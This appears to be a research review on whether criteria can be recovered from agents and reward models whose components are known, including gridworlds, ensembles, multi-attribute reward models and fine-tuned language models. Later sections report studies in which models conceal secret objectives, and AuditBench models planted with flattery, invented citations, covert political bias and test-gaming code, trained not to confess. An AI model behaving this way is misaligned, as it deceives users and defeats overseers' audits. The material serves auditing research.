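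Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, used a version with the correct formula. For each task, they also estimated a separate discount factor, which determines how quickly an object's influence fades with distance. They report that the method accurately recovered the rewards and discount factors of simulated agents on a grid, given enough data. They then applied it to 25 people walking through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 meters that contained a path, blue spheres as targets and red cubes as obstacles. Each person completed four trials under each of four instructions: follow the path only, follow the path and avoid the obstacles, follow the path and collect the targets, or do all three.

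The people's true weights are unknown, but the instructions provide a partial check. The estimated weight for obstacles rose when the instructions mentioned obstacles, and likewise for targets. Zhang and colleagues also combined the weights from the two instructions with two tasks each, and compared the result with the weights estimated when people did all three:

| Task | Combined from two-task trials | Estimated from three-task trials |
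|---|---|---|
| Collecting targets | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Following the path | 0.408 | 0.398 |

The close match suggests that the weights describe something stable about how people walk. The method also gave weight to obstacles when the instructions did not mention them, which is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a habit of avoiding real obstacles, which is plausible because people did leave the path to avoid the cubes. But the estimated weight alone would not show whether the method had detected a goal that people did not have.

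Predictions of people's movements are weaker evidence for the weights. When people did all three tasks, the model's predicted direction was off by an average of 27.7 degrees, compared with 51.1 for a standard method without modules. But a simpler modular model, which gave every instructed task the same weight and estimated only the discount factors, was off by 29.8 degrees. Estimating the weights therefore improved the predictions by only about 2 degrees, so a model could predict well even if its weights were quite wrong.

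This experiment did not test whether the method can find the number of criteria, because Zhang and colleagues chose the three tasks in advance. Their method includes a penalty that can remove unnecessary tasks, but its best setting was close to zero. They also say more study is needed on whether people add up the values of the tasks, as the method assumes. If people instead followed whichever task had the most at stake, as in W-learning, the method would still return three weights.

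### Editing a network that has no separate heads

The maze-solving network of Mini and colleagues is a more realistic case, because nobody designed it to have separate parts. It was rewarded only for reaching the cheese but sometimes heads for the top-right corner, so its true criteria are unknown. Interventions inside the network can provide evidence about those criteria, though they are less precise than switching off a head.

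Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by editing one of the 32,768 activations about halfway through its network. When they set an activation in a channel that tracks the cheese to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels. Moving the actual cheese to the square worked better than either edit.

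They also tried to weaken and strengthen each goal. They recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to head for the cheese in a test of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting that vector did not make the network less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

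The combined result is some evidence that the two goals depend on partly separate mechanisms. But neither vector works like the multiplier on a head, which should strengthen a criterion when raised and weaken it when lowered. An experimenter who only added the cheese vector would wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to the network's choices. Experimenters therefore need to try both adding and subtracting such vectors, and a null result in one direction is weak evidence that a criterion is absent.

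Testing this network for preference cycles would also require different mazes, because each maze offers only two goals, which is too few for a cycle. The experimenter could place two or three pieces of cheese in different positions, but the network was not trained on such mazes, so its choices might result from the unfamiliar setup rather than from its preferences.

### Training behavior into a chosen part

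The method in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between designing separate heads and searching for criteria afterwards. It controls which part of a network learns from which data. In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient, which determines how each parameter should change. Gradient routing blocks the gradient everywhere except in the chosen part, but the whole network can still help produce the output.

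In one experiment, an agent trained on a 5×5 grid containing a diamond square and a ghost square. Its network had two sub-networks, called experts, one for each square, and a gate that set the weight of each expert. In some episodes, the trainer could observe which square the agent had reached. Only the expert for that square then learned from the episode, and the gate learned to activate that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network learned in the ordinary way.

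After training, Cloud and colleagues switched off the ghost expert, and the agent went mainly for diamonds. The method worked to some extent even when the trainer could observe only 1% of the squares. At 5%, the agent performed about as well as agents the group trained by other methods with six times as much observation. By contrast, an agent trained with penalties for reaching observed ghosts learned to avoid ghosts when the trainer could observe the square and to seek out nearby ones when it could not.

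This is the only experiment in this section in which researchers switched off a part with a known role and measured how an agent's choices between goals changed. It shows that head removal can work in a network that learned mostly from unlabeled episodes. Cloud and colleagues suggest this happens because a part that has begun to handle a task keeps improving at it, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. The experimenter therefore knows which behavior the training directed to each expert, but has to test whether the behavior stayed there.

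The agent could also be a useful source of preference cycles. Its gate computes the experts' weights from the whole grid, so the weights can depend on which options are present. With three kinds of square and three experts, an experimenter could present the squares in pairs, look for cycles, and then switch off one expert at a time. Holding the experts' weights constant would test whether the gate caused a cycle. This might not remove every cycle, because each expert also takes both squares as input and could value one differently depending on the other.

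Removing a part can do more general damage in a larger network. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a chosen region. When they removed the region, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. They then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text.

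If an experimenter had tested this model for preference cycles immediately after the removal, a cycle might have disappeared simply because the model no longer worked properly. As a control, the experimenter could remove an unrelated region whose removal raises error on general text by a similar amount. If the cycle disappears then too, its disappearance after the first removal is not evidence about the criterion in the original region.

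## Reward-model ensembles and reward models with several attributes

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Most reward models are themselves language models with a different output layer, so they are much closer to frontier systems than gridworld agents are. Some have several parts that the designer combines by a known formula. Whether these are good known agents depends on whether the parts correspond to criteria and whether the formula allows cycles.

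### Ensembles and their combining rules

A language model in training can find answers that exploit a reward model's errors and score well without being good. To make this harder, developers train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared four ways to combine the scores: the mean, the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes answers the models disagree on.

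Suppose three members score answer A at 9, 3 and 7, answer B at 6, 7 and 2, and answer C at 4, 5 and 8:

| Rule | A | B | C | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | A, C, B |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Lowest score | 3 | 2 | 4 | C, A, B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | C, A, B |
| Vote on each pair | – | – | – | Cycle |

The first four rules give each answer a single score that does not depend on the alternatives, so they cannot produce a cycle, no matter how much the members disagree. If the members vote on each pair instead, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An experimenter who wants the ensemble to cycle can switch to voting without retraining anything.

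Voting also avoids a calibration problem. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not change how well it fits the data. Suppose one member scores response A at 3 and B at 2, and a second scores A at 1 and B at 2. The worst-case rule picks B. If the second member's scores were both 2 points higher, its preferences would be the same, but the rule would pick A. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training to keep the members' scores on a common scale. The mean and pairwise votes do not need this correction, because adding a constant to a member's scores does not change which response they favor.

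Even a voting ensemble will rarely produce a preference cycle. If three members each ranked three answers at random, their votes would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Members that mostly agree would produce fewer cycles, so the experimenter would have to search the members' scores for sets of answers that produce one.

### Why members are not criteria

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They trained each copy five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On two tasks, summarizing forum posts and giving helpful replies, the 25 models predicted held-out human choices about equally well, with a standard deviation in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

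Yet the models often disagreed. Given two answers, models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 78% to 81% of the time, and models from the same run did so 86% to 90% of the time. Given 16 answers, models from different runs agreed on the best one only 39% to 45% of the time, although chance agreement would be about 6%.

These figures are compatible with a single shared criterion. If each model independently differed from a common ranking on 11% of pairs, two models would agree about 80% of the time. Several criteria that usually favor the same answer could produce the same rate, so the number of criteria can't be inferred from agreement alone.

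The reward models' shared errors are better evidence that they have standards in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models, each against a different member of an ensemble, three of them wrote about half of their helpful replies as lists. So did a language model trained against the whole ensemble. Only about 8% of replies in the human preference data were lists, and people did not prefer them. Training against the ensemble for summarization roughly doubled the length of the summaries, although people in the data only slightly preferred longer ones. The reward models had therefore learned similar preferences that the human choices barely supported.

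An ordinary ensemble is a poor agent for testing methods that count criteria, because the experimenter knows how many members it has but not how many criteria. An ensemble with each member trained on a different kind of rating, such as helpfulness or brevity, would be better. A voting ensemble trained on one kind of rating with different seeds would still be useful as a control. Any cycles in its preferences would probably come from errors that differ between members, and a method that reported one criterion per member would be wrong.

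### Separate scores for separate attributes

Each output of a multi-attribute reward model has its own training target. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. An 8-billion-parameter language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer converts its final activations into the 19 predictions. The earlier HelpSteer project also trained a model to predict several ratings at once.

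A small gating network then assigns weights to the attributes. It sees only the prompt, and its weights are never negative and add up to 1. For prompt *x* and answer *y*, the final score is

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) [*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) − λᵢ *r*ᵥ(*x*, *y*)],

where *r*ᵢ is the predicted rating for attribute *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *r*ᵥ is the predicted verbosity. The subtraction is there because most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference data set.

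ArmoRM's weights are fixed within one prompt, so its preferences on that prompt are always transitive. The weights change across prompts, so pooled comparisons can cycle, as the delivery robot's choices did when its weights changed between questions. Suppose a reward model has two attributes, helpfulness and safety. On a math prompt, where helpfulness has most of the weight, it ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst. On a prompt about dangerous chemicals, where safety has most of the weight, it ranks them C, B, A. If an analyst compares A with B and B with C on the math prompt, but C with A on the chemicals prompt, the combined data contain a cycle.

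Comparing all three pairs on every prompt removes this cycle. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, the winner of any pair changes at most once. Whichever answer wins on most prompts therefore also wins on the prompt with the median weight, so the majority choices follow that prompt's ranking. This argument does not extend to three attributes. If the model puts nearly all the weight on a different attribute for each of three equally common prompts, it behaves like the random-component robot and its majority choices can cycle. A cycle in balanced data shows that a model of this form has at least three attributes. This result requires each answer's attribute scores to stay the same across prompts, which ArmoRM does not guarantee because it processes the prompt and the answer together.

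ArmoRM has a known combining rule and weights that an experimenter can read and change. Setting an attribute's weight to zero is equivalent to removing a head, except that verbosity would still affect the score through the penalties on the other attributes. It is less clear that the model has 19 separate criteria, because all 19 predictions come from the same activations and the strong correlations with verbosity suggest that many of them overlap. The helpfulness output also predicts what raters called helpful, and their ratings may partly reflect length or tone.

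*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for examining such models. One tool compares the directions in the network's activations that the model uses to score two attributes, and classifies them as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. This could help identify duplicates among the 19 outputs. However, two outputs with orthogonal directions can still rise and fall together if the activations along those directions are correlated.

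Nadaf also tested whether one can find the causes of a score by dividing it among the network's parts. The final activations are the sum of what each layer adds, so every layer makes a measurable contribution to the score. Nadaf calculated these contributions for about 695 pairs of answers, then swapped activations between the preferred and rejected answers to see how the score changed. The size of a part's contribution was a poor guide to the effect of swapping its activations. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in Skywork, a reward model with one output. One likely reason is that later layers respond to a change in an earlier layer and can compensate for it. An experimenter therefore cannot identify the mechanism behind a criterion just by finding the parts that contribute most to its score.

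### Labelers whose majorities cycle

The people who supply the training preferences may have different criteria, and their majority choices can form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even if each person is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a score for each answer can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

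Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three answers and found that about 6% had cyclic majorities. They treated every combination of shares as equally likely, so the 6% figure is not an estimate of how often real labelers' majorities cycle.

Their theorems for larger sets also start from labelers who each have a strict ranking. If at least three labelers draw their rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle among *n* answers is at least

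1 − *c*₁*e*^(−*c*₂*n*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. A simple calculation shows why the probability approaches 1. Fifty answers contain 16 triples with no answers in common. For three labelers, each triple has a 5.6% chance of a cycle, independently of the others. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 1 − (17/18)^16, or 60%, even without counting the thousands of overlapping triples.

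Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to answers of unequal popularity. Each answer has a weight, and a labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of answers grows, so no answer can become overwhelmingly better than the others.

The cycles in the theorem arise because a small group of labelers is an imperfect sample of the population, much as noise produces cycles in a small sample of one agent's choices. Under this model, all labelers' choices between pairs of answers follow a single Bradley–Terry model, so for a fixed set of answers with different weights, the majorities settle into a single ranking as the number of labelers grows. The cycles are therefore not evidence that the population contains groups with different criteria.

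Training a reward model can also erase disagreement among labelers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. If the rankings of three equal-sized groups of labelers form a Condorcet cycle over three answers, all three answers have the same Borda count, so the reward model gives them equal scores. Its choices then show no preference among the answers, even though the training data reflect three different rankings.

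The combining rule depends on how the developer prepares the data. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so a score can reproduce all three majority preferences. But B beats a randomly chosen rival 70% of the time and A only 60%, so the usual training method puts B first. Some developers replace the individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and here puts A first.

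Whether a cycle is visible also depends on how finely a reward model distinguishes answers. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider a cycle among answers A, B and C in which each majority is two-thirds. If the model's internal features do not distinguish A from C, it must give them equal scores and predict an even split between them. Even a model whose features distinguish all three answers cannot fit the cycle, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, while the differences between scores always add up to zero.

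Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable prediction error is the sum of two parts, one from merging answers and one from fitting a single score to inconsistent preferences. In their experiments on simulated labelers and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, finer features reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An analyst who groups similar answers before looking for cycles may therefore find fewer cycles even if the labelers' preferences haven't changed.

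The simulated labelers in this study could serve as an agent whose reward components are known. They belong to several types, whose preferences combine a ranking, a cyclic part that differs between types, and noise. Each type chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, so the combined choices form the kind of mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit. Dong and colleagues measured how well a single score fitted these choices. A recovery test would also fit mixtures and compare their components with the original types.

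### Preference models that can represent cycles

The General Preference Model replaces each answer's score with a vector and calculates the preference between two answers as a sum of disc games. It can therefore learn cycles that no ordinary reward model can represent. The hybrid model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score to this cyclic part, so it can represent a ranking and a cycle separately.

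The separate score helps when one answer beats every member of a cycle. A General Preference Model with two numbers per answer is a single disc game and cannot represent this pattern, because the points of the cycle must surround the origin, while an answer can beat them all only if they lie within the same half-circle. With four numbers per answer, the model can represent some examples. The hybrid can represent any such cycle by giving the dominant answer a high enough score.

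To test this, the researchers built preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a data set in which each prompt has four answers rated on several dimensions, such as helpfulness and honesty. They chose three answers so that A beat B on one dimension, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, and labeled the winner of each pair as the preferred answer. In some data sets they added a fourth answer that beat the others on all three dimensions.

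Both kinds of model first learned to recognize the dominant answer, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, as expected for a model that gets the three pairs with the dominant answer right and guesses on the other three. They then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster and reached a higher final accuracy than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer. The version with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the theory.

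This experiment shows that the models can learn planted cycles, but it does not test whether they recover the three rating dimensions that produced them. The reported measure is accuracy on pairs, and one disc game can represent a three-answer cycle whatever its source. It is also harder to say what a correct answer would be, because the researchers let a different dimension decide each pair, whereas an agent would need some rule for choosing the dimension. A majority vote across the same ratings might not produce a cycle.

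The hybrid's cyclic part can also contain some ranking. The separation requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of an individual vector. With a nonzero average, the cyclic part can favor some answers over others overall, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are. Training the hybrid on ratings from one dimension would be a useful control, since any remaining cyclic part would be a false alarm.

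The hybrid also performed slightly better on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing good answers. With a small base model, its average accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary reward model and 56.4% for the better General Preference Model. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for each of the others. These gains are weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because the extra vectors may have helped the hybrid learn a better ranking.

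### Rewriting one attribute of an answer

An experimenter who cannot separate a reward model's criteria internally can edit the text and measure how the score changes. Ideally, the experimenter would compare two versions of each answer that differ in only one attribute. Comparing existing answers is not enough, because if long answers also tend to be more accurate, they may score higher even when the reward model ignores length.

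Language models can write such versions, but they tend to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, for example, a language model makes a positive review negative, then makes the result positive again. The method compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel out.

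The method gives correct average effects under two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the language model must correct typos equally often whether it makes a review positive or negative. Second, the effect of these changes on the score must not depend on the attribute under study. If typos lowered the score more in positive reviews than in negative ones, the method's estimate could be wrong.

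Reber and colleagues checked the method on effects that should be close to zero. In one test, they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite method) gives an effect of −2 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite method) gives zero. Across the data set, the errors of the single-rewrite method and of a plain comparison grew with the number of typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

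The other test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because its output should not depend on length. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. As the correlation rose, the plain comparison showed a growing effect of length. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downward, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

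These tests check for false alarms but not for sensitivity, since a method that always returned zero would pass. An experimenter could measure sensitivity by adding a known bonus to the reward model's score, such as 1 point for every answer that begins with a vowel. The estimated effect should then rise by 1 point if every rewrite changes the first letter as instructed, and by less if some rewrites fail.

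On existing reward models, where the true effects are unknown, Reber and colleagues estimated much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with a plain comparison. When they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the HelpSteer data, the plain estimates changed but the double-rewrite estimates did not.

Rewriting can show that an attribute affects the score, but not how many criteria the reward model uses. A reward model with a single criterion, such as how professional an answer seems, could respond to spelling, tone and length. The method also averages over prompts, so if a model with prompt-dependent weights rewards detail on half the prompts and penalizes it equally on the others, the average effect is zero. Estimating the effect separately for each type of prompt would reveal these opposite effects.

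Rewriting answers could also help explain a cycle in a voting ensemble. Suppose three members judge helpfulness, safety and brevity, and their votes form a cycle. If the experimenter rewrites the answers to the same length and changes nothing else, the member that judges brevity becomes indifferent. The other two members then agree on one pair and tie on the other two, so the cycle disappears. Making the answers equal in an attribute that no member uses should leave the cycle intact. The experimenter should include such a rewrite as a control, because rewriting alone may disturb a cycle with small margins.

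## Language models trained with planted preferences

Reward models only score answers, but the tests are ultimately meant for language models that make choices themselves. Researchers can plant preferences in such a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). They then know which preferences they tried to teach, but not whether the model learned them.

### Planted attribute weights

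In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Each customer shopped for one kind of thing, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor.

Each question offered two options that differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each customer, Plunkett and colleagues drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the customer always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained the models on 50 choices per customer, without the weights. Common sense was no guide to the weights, because a customer was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

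The fine-tuned models then made 50 new choices for each customer. Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to find the weights that best fit these choices, and compared them with the planted weights. The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models may have learned the weights imperfectly, or 50 choices may be too few to estimate five weights precisely. Running the same regression on 50 choices generated by the planted rule would show how much of the error comes from the regression.

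Every customer has five planted criteria with fixed weights. Such an agent cannot have a preference cycle, by the earlier proof for weighted sums. A test that looks for cycles would therefore miss the planted preferences of all 100 customers, and any cycles it did find would come from the model learning those preferences imperfectly. Regression succeeds here because the experimenter specifies in advance which five attributes to include and that the agent adds them up.

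The study does not test whether the method can recover how many attributes matter, because the regression always returns five weights. The existing data could partly test this. About 50 of the 500 planted weights should lie within 10 points of zero by chance, and one could check whether the regression identifies those attributes as unimportant. A better test would add attributes that the planted rule ignores.

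A small change to the training could also produce cycles with a known cause. The experimenter could train the model on three customers who all shop for condos but weight the condos' features differently, then ask it to choose without naming a customer. If the model follows one of the three at random each time, its majority choices could cycle, and the experimenter would know how many rankings produced them. If it averages their weights instead, its choices will not cycle.

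### Asking the model

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. If both sets of weights are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 means that a reported weight has the right sign about 68% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports were almost unrelated to these weights.

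Training on the correct weights for half of the customers improved the models' reports for the other half, which reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting weights that nobody had planted. For 100 new customers, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for using such reports with ordinary models, although these weights still reflect what the models think fictional characters want. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models inspect their own processing or whether learning to choose in a certain way also teaches them to describe how they choose.

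A model might also conceal a criterion. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a task from a user and, in some runs, a second objective that it had to keep secret. When questioned, the model never admitted to the secret objective. Li and colleagues then trained it on 770 short examples of answering factual questions, sometimes wrongly, and admitting any errors. After this training, it admitted to almost every secret objective and wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1% of the runs without one. Most studies in this area lack such control runs. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. An objective learned in training may be much harder to report.

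### Finding the attributes behind a hidden rule

For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each question listed ten attributes, and the correct answer followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of them. A second language model, the investigator, saw ten questions with their answers and tried to infer the rule, including which attributes mattered.

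Zhong and colleagues scored identity recovery with the F1 score, which is twice the number of attributes correctly named, divided by the sum of the number named and the number in the true rule. The table shows the average F1 score for models that were not trained to explain their answers. It also shows the score, calculated from the formula, that an investigator would get by always naming all ten attributes.

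| Attributes in the rule | Answers only | Answers and relevance patching | Naming all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.6% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 90.2% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 67.9% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 56.7% | 57.1% |

Relevance patching, which traces how much each attribute contributed to the output inside the network, was the most helpful interpretability tool in the study. Several others, including sparse autoencoders (which break activations into more interpretable features), gave no reliable benefit. When the rule had four attributes, even relevance patching scored no better than naming every attribute. Having more than ten answers would help, as would choosing the questions instead of drawing them at random. Still, these rules are far simpler than a language model's preferences are likely to be, and the investigator had a complete list of candidate attributes.

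Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their answers truthfully and others to give false explanations that named the wrong attributes. Reading the start of the truthful explanations raised the average F1 score from 60.1% to 80.5%, while reading the false ones lowered it from 64.2% to 56.2%. Investigators who do not know which kind of model they have therefore cannot assume that an explanation will help.

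A yes-or-no rule of this kind also cannot produce a preference cycle, because it effectively gives each car a fixed score of 1 if acceptable or 0 if not. The models are useful for testing identity recovery, but a study of cycles would need to train them on pairs of cars, using a rule that allows cycles.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding hidden behaviors in a larger model. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviors. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

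Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of the model for each behavior, combining two ways of planting the behavior with two ways of teaching the model not to confess to it. To plant a behavior, they used either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, such as reports of fictional evaluations. To teach the model not to confess, they either trained it on conversations in which it did not reveal the behavior, or used a method called KTO, which also penalized conversations in which it confessed.

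An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
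| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model continue a text from an unusual position, for example by writing the user's next message instead of its own reply. Without the helper model, these tools worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

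Success depended heavily on the training method. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without KTO, but only 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with KTO. For this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped somewhat with the easiest group but slightly hurt, on average, with models that had KTO training.

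Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator could miss a behavior even when a tool produced the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A tool detected activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Methods that fit several rankings to the choices of language models without planted preferences pose a similar problem, because the analyst still has to work out what each ranking represents.

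These results are only indirect evidence about counting criteria, because AuditBench plants behaviors rather than competing criteria. A model can flatter everyone without weighing flattery against anything else. The closest case to competing criteria is the model that withholds information when a user might harm animals, since it puts animal welfare above helpfulness in some situations. The scoring also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behavior and an investigator isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviors could succeed 71% of the time by naming ten at random.

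Sheshadri and colleagues stored the planted behavior and the training against confession as separate changes to the network's weights, and added the two together. An experimenter could try to build a more suitable model by adding the changes for two planted behaviors in the same way. They could then check that the model shows both behaviors and ask it to choose between options that bring the two into conflict.

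### Recovering the reward from a trained language model

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes a way to try to reconstruct the reward that produced a model's behaviors, rather than look for the behaviors themselves. The experimenter trains a reward model to recognize toxic comments, then uses it to fine-tune a language model. The experimenter then uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function from the fine-tuned model and compares the estimate with the original reward model. The experimenter knows the true reward exactly, but the language model may not have fully learned to follow it.

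A simple calculation shows what such a method could recover at best. Developers often train a language model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and training succeeds completely, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose training makes answer A four times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The ratio between them has then grown by a factor of eight, so A's reward exceeds B's by β log 8, or about 2.08β.

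An experimenter who has the original model can therefore recover differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. But these are differences in total reward, and as with the fruit-collecting agent, there are infinitely many ways to divide the total into components. Even perfect recovery would therefore not show how many components there were. To identify them, the experimenter would need more information, such as several models trained with different weights on the same components.

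### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can test detection methods on it. The main objection to relying on model organisms is that planted traits may be easier to find than traits that arise in ordinary training, or may differ in kind. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models have this weakness, because brief training on a narrow topic may change only a small and recognizable part of the network.

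Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to plant three harmless traits in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait displayed it about equally often. In most cases, therefore, differences in detection could not be explained by one model showing the trait more than another.

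To make one of the seven methods more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the data in a late stage of the model's original training, rather than adding the trait to a finished model. This stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. The researchers also trained 96 "students", ordinary models that learned a trait by imitating the answers of a model that had it.

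One detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy in identifying the traits varied greatly:

| Model organisms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the trait in their original DPO data | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
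| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The ranking of the training methods changed with the trait, the detection tool and the original model. An earlier study had recommended adding unrelated data to the training to make traits harder to find. Doing so lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data usually had little effect, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

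Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every detection method on models trained in several ways, including students, and matching how strongly the models show the trait. This advice would also apply to methods that count criteria. However, a trait that is harder to detect is not necessarily more natural, and nobody knows which of these models, if any, most resembles a frontier model with a trait its developers did not intend. The tools in this study read or changed the models' activations. Results from a test that uses only choices might vary less between models with matched behavior, but this has not been shown.

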